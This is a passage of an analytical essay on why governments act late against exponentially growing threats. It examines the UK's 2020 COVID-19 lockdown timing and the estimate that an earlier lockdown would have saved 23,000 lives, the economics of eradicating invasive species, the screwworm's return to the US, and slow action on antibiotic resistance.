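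Both assumptions were doubtful. Hallett found that the fear that people would soon stop complying, known as "behavioural fatigue", had no basis in behavioural science. The strategy also required the government to know roughly how far away the peak was, but the government had too few tests to estimate this.

On 12 March the UK had 590 confirmed cases, but Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people were infected. "That is still a relatively small number," he said, according to ITV News' *Up to 10,000 people in UK could have coronavirus* (2020). He estimated that the UK was about four weeks behind Italy. City AM's *PM warns 'many more families will lose loved ones' to coronavirus* reported that the government stopped routinely testing people with symptoms the same day. This left it with little data on infections outside hospital.

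If tests miss nine infections in ten, confirmed cases lag infections by 3.3 doublings, or about ten days if infections double every three days. Vallance allowed for this undercount in his estimate. A change in the share of infections that tests find is harder to correct for. When infections grow faster than the supply of tests, confirmed cases rise more slowly than infections, so the doubling time looks longer than it is.

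The figures were late as well. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), the record of the 13 March meeting, attributes an underestimate of cases to a lag of 5 to 7 days in the data, and states that the UK might be further along the epidemic curve than previously thought. If infections double every three days, they grow three- to fivefold during such a lag. Yet the minutes also record "no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay" household isolation or distancing for vulnerable people.

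The plan collapsed over the next few days. Modelling showed that the epidemic would overwhelm hospitals even with the measures then under discussion. A study from Imperial College London projected 250,000 deaths under the existing plan and more than 500,000 with no measures, as Oman Observer's *Sobering COVID-19 study prompted UK to toughen approach* reported. On 16 March the government asked people to distance themselves from others and whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. A day later Vallance told MPs that 55,000 infections was a "reasonable ballpark", according to Kennedy's *Coronavirus* (2020). His earlier estimate of 10,000 infections on 12 March was probably too low, because even doubling every three days would have brought the total to only about 32,000 by 17 March.

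Vallance told MPs in July 2020 that the advice had changed because the epidemic turned out to be doubling every three days instead of every six or seven (quoted on the blog julesandjames, 2023). But on 18 March, Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, sent Johnson a paper that still assumed numbers were doubling every 5 to 6 days (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). London had 800 intensive care beds and COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them, so Whitty expected the beds to run out in 15 days. Going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, so if each took three days, London had nine days left.

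On 23 March, SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days. *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) warned that London could exceed its hospital capacity within ten days. When Johnson announced the lockdown that evening, almost 300 people had died, more than 100 of them in the previous two days.

Poor data explain some of the delay, but officials knew the data were poor. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) "emphatically" rejected the claim that the country was surprised in early March by how far along the epidemic curve it was. Italy's hospitals were already in crisis, and a government that knows it is short of tests should expect more infections than it has confirmed.

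### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett's best-known finding is that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure comes from a model that Knock, Whittles and colleagues at Imperial College London described in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021). The model simulated people of different ages as they caught the virus, became infectious, and recovered or died. It covered England's seven health service regions and treated care homes separately. The team adjusted the model until it matched records of deaths, hospital patients, test results, social contacts and antibodies in blood donors, then reran it with different lockdown dates.

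| Change to the first lockdown | Estimated deaths in England | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48,600 by 1 July | |
| Start a week earlier | 25,600 by 1 July | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Start a week later | 132,800 by 1 July | 91,900 to 180,700 |
| End two weeks earlier | 9,400 more by 2 December | 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more |
| End two weeks later | 8,300 fewer by 2 December | 1,100 to 14,100 fewer |

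Moving the start of the lockdown by one week would have changed the death toll more than moving its end by two weeks, because infections were multiplying in March and falling in May. The ranges are wide, though. The range for an earlier start implies that about 10,000 to 33,000 of the 48,600 deaths would have been avoided. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier.

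Hallett's summary said that modelling "has established" the 48% reduction. In February 2026 the UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording hid the uncertainty. The regulator also corrected what the number means. Neil Ferguson, who leads the Imperial group, confirmed that the model had moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown forward by a week. The 23,000 deaths are therefore the estimated effect of delaying the whole sequence. Moving only the lockdown to 16 March, with no week of voluntary measures before it, would presumably have saved fewer people. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite, but said that Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence she had heard.

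The Oxford researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson raised broader objections, which Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports. Nobody can test how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. It is plausible that people would have complied less on 16 March, when far fewer had died. Heneghan and Jefferson also point out that many people were already seeing less of each other before 23 March, so the model may credit the law with what people did for themselves. (Their complaint that no scientific journal published the work is wrong, as *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021.)

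The statisticians Wood and Wit had made a similar but much more detailed criticism in their 2021 paper *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* In the Imperial model, the trend in transmission could change direction only on chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model so that transmission could change smoothly at any time, and corrected two of the delays it assumed between infection and hospital. In their version, infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the original model gave no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died if the lockdown had started on a different date.

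Both versions use deaths and hospital admissions to estimate infections weeks earlier, so a small error in the assumed lag between infection and admission or death can move the estimated peak from one side of 23 March to the other. The timing of the peak matters a great deal for judging whether the legal lockdown turned the epidemic around, but less for judging the harm done by delay. If voluntary distancing and the measures of 16 March were already enough to bring infections down, starting them a week earlier would still have saved many lives.

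Other models also find that earlier action would have prevented many deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a simpler method, based on confirmed cases in England, and shifted the timing of both voluntary and compulsory measures. It estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths by 1 June. *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) used data on people's movements to model infections within and between counties. It estimated that the same measures a week earlier would have prevented roughly half of the deaths reported by 3 May.

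### Why a week did not multiply deaths by five

Infections that double every three days grow fivefold in a week. A week's delay had a smaller effect on deaths in the Imperial model, where acting a week earlier would have divided deaths by 1.9 and waiting another week would have multiplied them by 2.7.

The speed of growth may explain part of the difference. Knock and colleagues estimated that each infected person at first infected 2.8 others. If the average gap between a person's infection and the infections they cause is six days, infections grow about 3.3-fold in a week. They would grow fivefold if the gap were about four and a half days.

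Care homes are another reason why a large effect on infections can become a much smaller effect on deaths. They accounted for 28% of COVID-19 deaths in England up to 1 August. In the model, infections inside them kept rising after lockdown began, because a lockdown keeps households apart but does little to separate people who live in the same building. If an earlier lockdown had prevented no deaths in care homes but had cut all other deaths 3.3-fold, total deaths would have fallen by half. That is a rough calculation, and an earlier lockdown would surely have kept the virus out of some homes.

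Growth also slows when an epidemic has already infected many people. A further week of delay raised deaths by 117% in London, where the epidemic started early, and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, although the regional estimates are very uncertain.

Studies that count cases across a whole population give results closer to the simple arithmetic. For England, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that acting one week earlier would have prevented 74% of confirmed cases by 1 June, and acting two weeks earlier 93%, so each week cut cases nearly fourfold. These estimates may be too high, because some of the early growth in confirmed cases came from wider testing. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a German study in which moving the start of distancing by five days changed total cases at least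 threefold. It also cites a Chinese model in which acting five days early gave 40,991 cases by the end of April and acting five days late gave 351,874, a difference of just over three doublings for a ten-day delay.

A week's delay in locking down does much less harm if people have already changed their behaviour. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, found that starting most of their lockdowns a week or two earlier would have substantially reduced hospital admissions. Starting the second lockdown a week earlier would have made no clear difference, because people's contacts were already declining when it began.

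### What lockdown cost, and whether Britain could have avoided it

Opponents of lockdown stress harms that a count of COVID-19 deaths leaves out. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023) lists damage to mental health and schooling, untreated illness, and a 10% fall in national output in 2020. Some of that fall would have happened without a lockdown, since people avoid shops and restaurants when a dangerous virus is spreading. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that official statistics overplayed the risk from the virus and underplayed the risks of the measures. They doubt that the measures saved life on balance, and estimate that the measures cost more than £30,000 per year of life saved, the usual limit for a National Health Service treatment.

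The government had no good answer to such arguments because it had done little to compare the harms of a lockdown with its benefits. According to the *Eighteenth SAGE meeting on Covid-19* (2020), on the day of the lockdown advisers expected that some of those who would die of the virus were already in the last year of their lives, and asked for an estimate of excess deaths that included deaths from the measures. BBC News reported that ministers had no formal way to weigh harms to mental health or education. Hallett found that none of the four governments had properly examined the effects of a lockdown or planned how to end one. She still rejects the view that they were wrong to impose it, because by 23 March they had clear advice that without it an unacceptable number of people would die.

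Even people who think lockdown did great harm have a strong reason to want earlier action. In the simpler English model, acting a week earlier cut the time England needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Hallett writes that if the government had brought in measures short of lockdown before 16 March, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary.

She is right to say "conceivably", since the Imperial estimate does not test milder measures without a lockdown. No one could have judged the measures of 16 March by the 23rd either. Pellis and colleagues found that distancing typically takes at least nine days to show in case counts, so the first clear results would have arrived around 25 March. London seemed to have ten days of hospital capacity left, and if the government had waited for results that proved disappointing, it would have used up most of that time. Two weeks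 earlier, it could have waited to see whether the milder measures worked. Wood and Wit's analysis gives some support to the hope that those measures would have been enough, so critics who cite it against the lockdown are also, perhaps unintentionally, making a case for acting sooner.

### The delays that followed

The UK government was slow to act again in the autumn, which suggests that ministers' inexperience with a doubling epidemic does not fully explain their delay in March. Hallett notes that by September scientists understood the virus better, testing had expanded, data arrived faster, and each government had ample warning that infections were rising. The UK government still tried weak restrictions first. She thinks a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or avoided the national lockdown that England entered on 5 November.

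This is a problem for the view that people misjudge exponential growth. Earlier experiments suggest the bias can survive experience, but in autumn ministers didn't have to rely on intuition, because advisers were telling them what would happen. According to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions. That looks more like indecision between two harms, one of them immediate and certain to make people angry, than a failure to see the growth.

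However, this doesn't prove that he was avoiding blame, because he had seen what the first lockdown did and may have sincerely judged a second one too harmful. The benefit of going earlier is also less certain than Hallett suggests. *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths* compared several possible lockdowns and found that starting around 5 November gave roughly the largest reduction in deaths. Its main scenario was a four-week lockdown, which would have ended earlier if it had started earlier, with more of the winter still to come.

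The rest of the UK offers a rough comparison, since all four governments had lived through the same spring. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives the dates. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began a two-week lockdown on 23 October. Its whole Cabinet was closely involved in decisions, so inattention does not explain the 18-day gap. In Northern Ireland, advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions and a politically divided executive agreed to four. It then extended them for a week, let them lapse for a week, and brought them back for two. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Scotland's epidemic differed from the others, but it seems unlikely that its ministers simply understood exponential growth better. Political divisions more plausibly explain what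 happened in Northern Ireland, which fits the view that incentives and procedures cause delay.

Alpha, a more transmissible variant, then emerged in Kent. Hallett calls such a variant "entirely foreseeable". Cases rose rapidly, but the four governments kept their plans to relax the rules for Christmas until infections had reached critical levels. Another lockdown followed in January 2021. Ministers may have underestimated how fast the variant would spread. But they had also made a popular promise with a fixed date, and breaking it early would have disappointed millions of families over a danger that most of them could not yet see.

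The governments did better with Delta, which emerged in March 2021. They postponed planned relaxations so that more people could be vaccinated first. Hallett concludes that they had learned from the earlier lockdowns. Ministers may have better understood how quickly a variant takes over, as the cognitive view would suggest, but their incentives had also changed. Postponing a relaxation is easier than closing businesses that are already open, and ministers could point to the additional people protected by vaccination during each week of waiting. The response to Delta shows that the same institutions could act sooner, but not whether they did so because they understood the risk better or because the choice was easier.

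The governments also learned only limited lessons. Advisers had repeatedly named a variant that could escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk, but the governments had no detailed plan for one when Omicron arrived in late 2021. Omicron was milder than earlier variants, but it infected so many people that more than 30,000 died with COVID-19 in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022.

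## Whether early action is cheaper: evidence from invasive species

Estimates of the harm caused by delaying lockdowns in March 2020 depend on models, because nobody can observe what would have happened with an earlier lockdown. Introduced species offer a different kind of evidence. People have carried thousands of plants and animals outside their native ranges, and agencies have tried hundreds of times to remove invasive species, the ones that spread and do damage. The records cover failed and successful removals, as well as many introduced species that have done no known harm, so they can help show whether early action is still cheaper after counting the false alarms.

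### How a species spreads and the options shrink

Species arrive as seeds in soil, insects in packing wood, larvae in ships' ballast water or plants that escape from gardens. Many die out. Those that breed often stay scarce for years, sometimes decades, then spread quickly, and slow down as they fill the suitable habitat. This S-shaped path is called the invasion curve, and the usual model is logistic growth.

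Part of the quiet period is just the early stage of exponential growth. A weed that covers 100 square metres and doubles its area every two years takes 13 years to reach one hectare, and another 13 to reach 100 hectares. But some species do go a long time without spreading. They may lack mates, an insect to pollinate them, a run of warm winters or a road to travel along. While the area isn't growing, a manager can't estimate a doubling time and has no local evidence that the species will ever spread.

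Before a species arrives, a government can try to keep it out by inspecting cargo or requiring exporters to treat wooden packaging. Once it has arrived, managers can attempt eradication, which means removing every individual from an area that the species is unlikely to recolonise. If it has spread too far for that, they can try to contain it by clearing it from everywhere beyond a boundary. If containment fails, the only option left is permanent control, in which landowners suppress the species every year where it does the most damage.

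Eradication ends the yearly cost only if it is complete. If managers kill 99% of the weed in the example and stop, it will cover its old area again in about 13 years. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization, 2007) advises against an attempt unless managers can stop new arrivals and have enough money to finish. Finishing can take many years because buried seeds may sprout long after the last visible plant has gone.

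### Eradication success by area

The best-known figures come from California, where Rejmánek and Pitcairn reviewed attempts to eradicate weeds in 2002. EPPO gives these success rates:

| Infested area | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 hectare | Almost all |
| 1 to 100 hectares | About 30% |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | About 25% |

Most of the drop in the chance of success comes soon after the first hectare. For the weed in the example, managers who find it within about 13 years will almost certainly succeed. After that their chances are poor, and waiting longer makes them only slightly worse.

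The work keeps growing, though. EPPO describes a scoring system that estimates the effort of eradication as

A × (L + D + B + C)

where A is the infested area. The other letters are scores for how hard the sites are to reach, how hard the plant is to detect, how it reproduces, and how many treatments it takes to kill. If the scores stay the same, the effort doubles whenever the area does.

The Californian figures probably exaggerate the benefit of acting early, because some of the small infestations would have died out on their own. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because managers don't try to eradicate every large infestation. If they choose the most promising ones, the true odds of eradication for large areas are worse than 25%.

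Later research links success more clearly to the size of the infested area than to the speed of the response. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* tested four factors thought to affect success, using 136 campaigns against plants, invertebrates and plant diseases. Local campaigns did better than regional or national ones. The time managers took to react made no detectable difference, nor did their knowledge of the species or whether the infestation was on an island. The result for reaction time makes sense if species spread at very different speeds, since a slow one may still cover less than a hectare after ten years. However, a larger analysis found that campaigns did better when they started within four years of somebody noticing the problem.

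New Zealand's experience is much less encouraging than California's. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* covers 111 programmes run by the Department of Conservation. Four had removed every known plant, 21 had been abandoned, and the rest were still going, some of them making progress. Each of the four successful programmes covered less than a hectare in total, but so did many that had not succeeded, and the starting area had no effect on progress overall. In many of the abandoned programmes, managers seem to have misjudged how far the weed had spread. A patch that looks like half a hectare may be part of a much larger infestation, so a quick response also needs a thorough search.

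Late action also has a better chance of success against some animals than against plants, which can leave seeds in the soil. Of 15 large campaigns to remove mammals such as muskrat, coypu and mink from parts of northern Europe, 12 succeeded, over an average area of 2,627 square kilometres.

### A model of the cost of delay

Ecologists have tried to put a price on waiting. In one model, a species does damage D(t) in year t, and managers begin spending after a delay of τ years. Their spending M follows its own curve from that point, and each dollar prevents E dollars of damage. As long as some damage remains, the total cost in year t is

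T(t) = D(t) − E · M(t − τ) + M(t − τ)

Management saves money only if E is greater than 1. The cost of inaction is this total minus what it would have been with an earlier start, added up over the years.

The modellers applied this to *Aedes* mosquitoes, which spread dengue and Zika, using costs recorded around the world. The damage records began in 1921 and the management records in 1976. The table shows the model's estimate of the extra cost of each starting date compared with 1969.

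| Start of management | Additional cost |
|---|---|
| 1973 | $0.3 billion |
| 1976 (actual) | $4.6 billion |
| 1980 | $16.2 billion |
| 1998 | $31.0 billion |
| Never | $32.3 billion |

For half a century, waiting adds almost nothing to the loss, but then half of the possible loss builds up in about seven years. An agency judging by past experience would have concluded in 1973 that it could safely wait.

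The dates are much less certain than they look. Most of the damage figures for the first 73 years were averages spread evenly over long periods, and the modellers replaced them with a series that grows by a constant factor each year. They had good reason to think costs had grown, but in choosing that series they partly assumed the slow start and sudden rise. They also removed the two largest management bills as outliers. In their model, yearly damage eventually falls to almost nothing, which is hard to believe because the mosquitoes still spread disease.

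A more basic limitation is that *Aedes* is one of the most damaging groups of invaders known. If a species is certain to do enormous harm and management is certain to work, early action will of course be cheaper, but in 1973 an agency would have had to choose among many species without knowing which would turn out like *Aedes*.

### What the world spends and loses

The *Aedes* records come from InvaCost, a database of published costs of invasive species. *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, by Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, used it to compare spending before and after species arrive. Counting only observed and reliably documented costs since 1960, the paper found $2.8 billion of spending before invasion, $72.7 billion of spending after it, and $1,130.6 billion of damage. On average, management began 11 years after the first reports of damage.

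Spending on prevention may be low because keeping a species out is cheap, or because records of what each species cost may omit a border inspection that stops many at once, so low spending doesn't prove neglect. The 11-year delay is better evidence of underreaction, since the damage was already visible by then. Cuthbert and colleagues also estimate that delay has cost the world about $1.2 trillion, but all the damage and management spending in their data add up to only slightly more. Either prompt action would have prevented nearly all of those costs, or the estimate includes modelled costs that nobody recorded.

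The most widely quoted global figure is higher still, at more than $423 billion a year. It comes from *The thematic assessment report on invasive alien species and their control* (2023) by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. The report also finds that the cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970, which means it has doubled every five years and grown about a thousandfold over five decades.

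Some of this growth must come from better reporting, since old damage can enter the record when researchers start to study a species' costs. The totals are also inconsistent. If annual costs quadrupled every decade and reached $423 billion, they would have added up to about $3.3 trillion by then, nearly three times the damage that Cuthbert and colleagues counted. The IPBES figure evidently includes costs that Cuthbert and colleagues excluded as unreliable or hypothetical.

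The true level could still be higher than either figure. North America and Oceania account for 84% of recorded management spending, which is surely more than their share of the problem. Invasive species also play a key role in 60% of extinctions, according to IPBES, and a lost species usually has no price. So the estimates may understate the harm while overstating its growth. A later study, since corrected (*Author Correction*, 2025), tried to fill the gaps using species' ranges and macroeconomic data. Ahmed, Bradshaw and colleagues note that there are few robust projections of future costs, and offer a method that combines logistic population growth with the cost at each population density.

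### Counting the false alarms

Most introduced species are not known to do harm. IPBES counts more than 37,000 species established outside their native ranges, of which more than 3,500, or a little under one in ten, have documented harmful effects. In Australia, governments had declared 429 of about 2,700 established foreign plants noxious or put them under other legal controls, which is about one in six. Both shares could rise, because some species are still in the lag before rapid spread and many others are unstudied. The harmful share is lower among all arriving species, since most never establish themselves.

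Early action against every newcomer would therefore mostly hit harmless species, but it could still pay. Let p be the probability that a species will become harmful, H the damage it would then do, q the chance that early action works, and c the cost of acting. Early action saves money on average if

p · q · H > c

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 newly established species will each do $8 million of damage. Early action costs $1 million per species, and we assume for now that it always works. Acting against all 1,000 costs $1 billion and prevents $800 million of damage, a net loss of $200 million.

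Screening can turn this loss into a gain. Assessors ask whether the species has become a pest elsewhere, whether the local climate suits it, and how it reproduces and travels. Suppose their test catches 80% of the harmful species and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The agency then acts against 80 harmful species and 180 harmless ones. It spends $260 million and prevents $640 million of damage, a net gain of $380 million, even though more than two-thirds of the species it targets are harmless.

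This result depends on early action working most of the time. If it works in only 30% of cases, as in California for infestations of 1 to 100 hectares, the agency spends more than the $192 million of damage it prevents, even with the screening. It breaks even at a success rate of about 41%. So unless New Zealand's disappointing results are typical, the case for acting on a warning is much stronger while the species covers less than a hectare.

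Acting against all 1,000 species in the example is a better policy than screening them if each harmful species would do more than $37 million of damage. The screening test misses 20 harmful species, and above that threshold they would cost more than the agency saves by leaving 720 harmless species alone. People who put present harms first and people who favour early action could accept the same screening test and still disagree, because they expect different amounts of damage from the species it misses.

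Agencies also have cheaper options than a separate campaign for each species. Treating ballast water or packing wood protects against hundreds of potential invaders at once, including ones nobody has identified, and national biosecurity systems rely heavily on such measures. If an agency refuses to allow imports of a new garden plant that would have been harmless, a nursery loses some sales, but that loss is small compared with the cost of searching the countryside for an invasive plant later.

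Managers of invasive species can screen a plant by its record in other countries and recognize the danger before the plant begins to spread locally. Health officials could not do this with the new coronavirus in January 2020, because it had no record anywhere.

### The return of the screwworm

Prevention can also lapse after it succeeds. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, wildlife, pets and occasionally people. It is native to the Americas, so it isn't strictly an introduced species, but it spreads like one when it returns to areas where people have eradicated it.

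The United States got rid of it by releasing huge numbers of sterile males, as Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, explains. A wild female that mates with one of them produces no viable offspring. If there are N wild males and S sterile ones, and they mix evenly and compete equally well, only a share N/(N + S) of matings succeed. A population that would otherwise multiply by λ in each generation (the Greek letter lambda) multiplies instead by

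λ · N / (N + S)

The wild population shrinks if S, the number of sterile males, is greater than (λ − 1) · N, where N is the number of wild males and λ is the population's growth factor per generation without releases. With fivefold growth per generation, sterile males have to outnumber wild ones by more than four to one. As the wild population falls, the same releases raise the ratio of sterile to wild males, and the decline speeds up. But once wild males exceed a quarter of the sterile ones, the same releases can only slow the population's growth.

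The United States declared the New World screwworm fly eradicated in 1966, but had 95,000 cases in 1972. It then worked with its neighbours to push the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and kept it out with a barrier of sterile flies in Panama. In 2023 Panama and Costa Rica reported a new outbreak, and the fly moved north again. On 3 June 2026, APHIS announced a case in a three-week-old calf in Texas (*USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*).

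American officials had expected the screwworm to arrive. Dudley Hoskins, an under secretary at the Department of Agriculture, said in the APHIS announcement that all models had shown the fly arriving in 2025, and that the government's efforts had bought time. *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US* (Saltman, 2026) reports that the ecologist Jeremy Radachowsky had also warned for years that it would return. Exponential growth bias therefore doesn't explain this failure well. It is less clear whether neglect does, because Saltman attributes the comeback to organised crime, and a barrier can fail even if its budget isn't cut when more infested animals get past it.

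By 6 November the United States had 116 confirmed cases, nearly 55% more than a week earlier. The total reached roughly 200 by the end of the month, judging by the figures in *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026). It would have passed 500 if cases had kept growing at the early-November rate. More than 100 of the cases came in November, three times as many as in October. Mexico still had more than 1,500 active cases. Some ranchers wanted the government to halt imports of live Mexican cattle again, but it refused.

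Charles calls the outbreak "still tiny" compared with the one in 1972. If monthly cases kept tripling, it would pass the 1972 total in May 2027. Cases are unlikely to keep growing that fast, because warm, humid weather helped the fly in November and winter should slow it. But a larger factory in Texas, able to release 300 million sterile flies a week, is not due to open until April 2027, nearly four years after the outbreak began in Panama. Until then, the authorities have to contain a growing fly population with fewer sterile flies than they plan to have.

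## Why decades of warnings about antibiotic resistance brought slow action

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them growing, and bacteria that can withstand an antibiotic are resistant to it. Scientists described the danger of resistance before most patients had taken their first antibiotic, and governments have received warnings about it ever since. Their delay in acting has lasted decades, compared with weeks for Covid-19 in early 2020. Because experts understood the risk so early, the case helps to separate ignorance from other causes of delay.

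### How resistance spreads

Bacteria make mistakes when they copy their DNA, so a large population usually includes a few that happen to resist a given drug. The drug kills the others and leaves these few to multiply, a process known as selection. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, one in a million of them resistant, and a course of treatment kills 99.99% of the rest. That leaves about 100,000 susceptible bacteria and 1,000 resistant ones, so about 1% are now resistant. If the population grows back to a billion in the same proportions, about 99% of the bacteria that survive a second course will be resistant.

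Each course in this example multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria by 10,000, so the resistant share follows a logistic curve toward 100%. Real infections are more complicated, because the immune system kills both kinds. Resistant bacteria often grow more slowly than susceptible ones when no drug is present, so resistance can decline after people stop using a drug, though usually more slowly than it rose.

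Bacteria can also get resistance from each other. Many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another, sometimes of a different species. A harmless gut bacterium can therefore pass resistance to a dangerous one. Some plasmids carry resistance genes for several drugs, so using any one of those drugs favours bacteria that resist them all.

### Warnings from 1945 to 2024

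Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave an early public warning in his Nobel lecture of December 1945. He described an imaginary Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. Mr X passes the surviving, resistant bacteria to his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. Britain made penicillin a prescription drug in 1947, but resistance spread in hospitals anyway. At one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the resistant share of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections rose from under 15% in 1946 to 59% in 1948.

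For about two decades, drug companies found new antibiotics faster than the old ones failed. During that time, waiting did little harm, and a government with other problems could reasonably leave this one alone. Waiting grew harder to justify as discoveries of new kinds of antibiotics became rare.

In 1969 a British committee led by the biologist Michael Swann warned about the low doses of antibiotics that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. The committee wanted farmers to stop using drugs that doctors relied on, such as penicillin and tetracyclines, as growth promoters. Britain adopted the rule in 1971, but vets could still prescribe those drugs and farmers could still buy other growth promoters. One of these, avoparcin, favoured bacteria that also resisted vancomycin, a related drug hospitals used for serious infections. The European Union banned avoparcin in 1997 and all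 antibiotic growth promoters in 2006, 37 years after Swann's report.

The World Health Organization published a global strategy on antibiotic resistance in September 2001, when most governments were thinking about terrorism. It adopted a global action plan in 2015, and the UN General Assembly issued a declaration in 2016 that set no target for reducing deaths. A second declaration, in 2024, set a target of cutting deaths 10% by 2030. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that action was lagging far behind two years later. Governments had repeatedly put off a follow-up meeting before scheduling it for December 2026, and only about 10% of national plans had adequate funding, according to the meeting's draft agreement.

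Britain took the warnings more seriously than most countries. According to the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), the government had written three five-year plans and spent over £560 million in four years. Antibiotic use in animals fell, but the government made "very little progress" in reducing resistant infections in people, and its latest targets are less ambitious than the previous ones. A government review in December 2026 found that the latest plan was not yet having the expected impact, according to Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026). Britain's response resembles the series of small adjustments that Maor calls directed underreaction.

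### How many people resistance kills

The most detailed estimates come from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), part of the Global Burden of Disease project. It estimates both attributable deaths, which would not have happened if the same infections had responded to antibiotics, and associated deaths, which would not have happened if the people with resistant infections had never been infected.

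Suppose 100 people have a resistant infection and 30 die of it, including 20 who would have died even if the drugs had worked. Resistance is then associated with 30 deaths, but only 10 are attributable to it. A new antibiotic could prevent about 10 of these deaths, while a vaccine against the infection could prevent all 30.

| Year | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.06 million | 4.78 million |
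| 2019 | 1.20 million | 4.94 million |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

From 1990 to 2021, deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance grew by only about 0.2% a year. The forecast implies growth of 1.8% a year from 2021 to 2050, a rate that would double the toll in 39 years. Most of that growth comes from a larger and older population. The age-adjusted death rate is forecast to fall, from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050.

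These figures are much lower than the best-known earlier estimate. In 2014 a review for the British government, led by the economist Jim O'Neill, estimated that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. That estimate assumed a steep rise in resistance and included HIV and malaria, so it does not measure the same thing as the newer forecast. But a minister who had planned around 10 million deaths could fairly ask why the newer forecast is so much lower.

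In more recent laboratory data, resistance is rising faster than deaths. *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (Wang, 2025) reports that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that the World Health Organization monitors, typically by 5% to 15% a year. At those rates, resistance doubles in 5 to 14 years. It did not rise in the remaining combinations, though, and laboratories may overstate resistance if doctors mainly send samples from patients whose first treatment failed.

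### Fast growth inside a slow total

Annual deaths associated with antibiotic resistance worldwide stayed nearly flat between 1990 and 2019, rising by 163,000, because large changes mostly cancelled out. A larger and older population would by itself have added 2.5 million deaths a year, and a rise in the share of infections that were resistant would have added another 675,000. But the death rate from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fell enough to lower the total by 3.1 million.

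From 1990 to 2021, annual deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance fell by 60% among children under five and rose by about 90% among people aged 70 and over. Annual deaths attributable to resistance to carbapenems, which doctors often keep as a last resort, rose by 89,200, more than the net rise of about 80,000 across all antibiotics.

American data show the same pattern over a shorter period. Carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales (CRE) are gut bacteria that cause serious infections in hospital patients. Some make enzymes that destroy carbapenem antibiotics. One of these enzymes, NDM, leaves very few drugs that work. CIDRAP's *US lab data show sharp increase in superbug incidence* gives figures for 29 states. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the four-year changes.

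| Infections | Change, 2019 to 2023 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CRE | +18% | 4% | 17 years |
| CRE that make a carbapenem-destroying enzyme | +69% | 14% | 5.3 years |
| CRE that make NDM | +461% | 54% | 1.6 years |

Anyone who watched only the first row would have thought the problem was growing at a manageable pace. Infections with bacteria that make KPC, previously the most common of these enzymes, fell over the same period, which hid part of the growth in NDM infections.

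The total number of resistant infections can stay nearly flat for years while a new type grows quickly. Suppose a country has 1,000 resistant infections a year, including 10 of a new type that grows by 54% a year, while the other 990 stay constant. After four years there are 56 infections of the new type, but the total has risen by less than 5%. If the other infections fall by 2% a year, the total after four years is 969, lower than at the start. If they stay constant, the new type outnumbers all the others before the end of the eleventh year.

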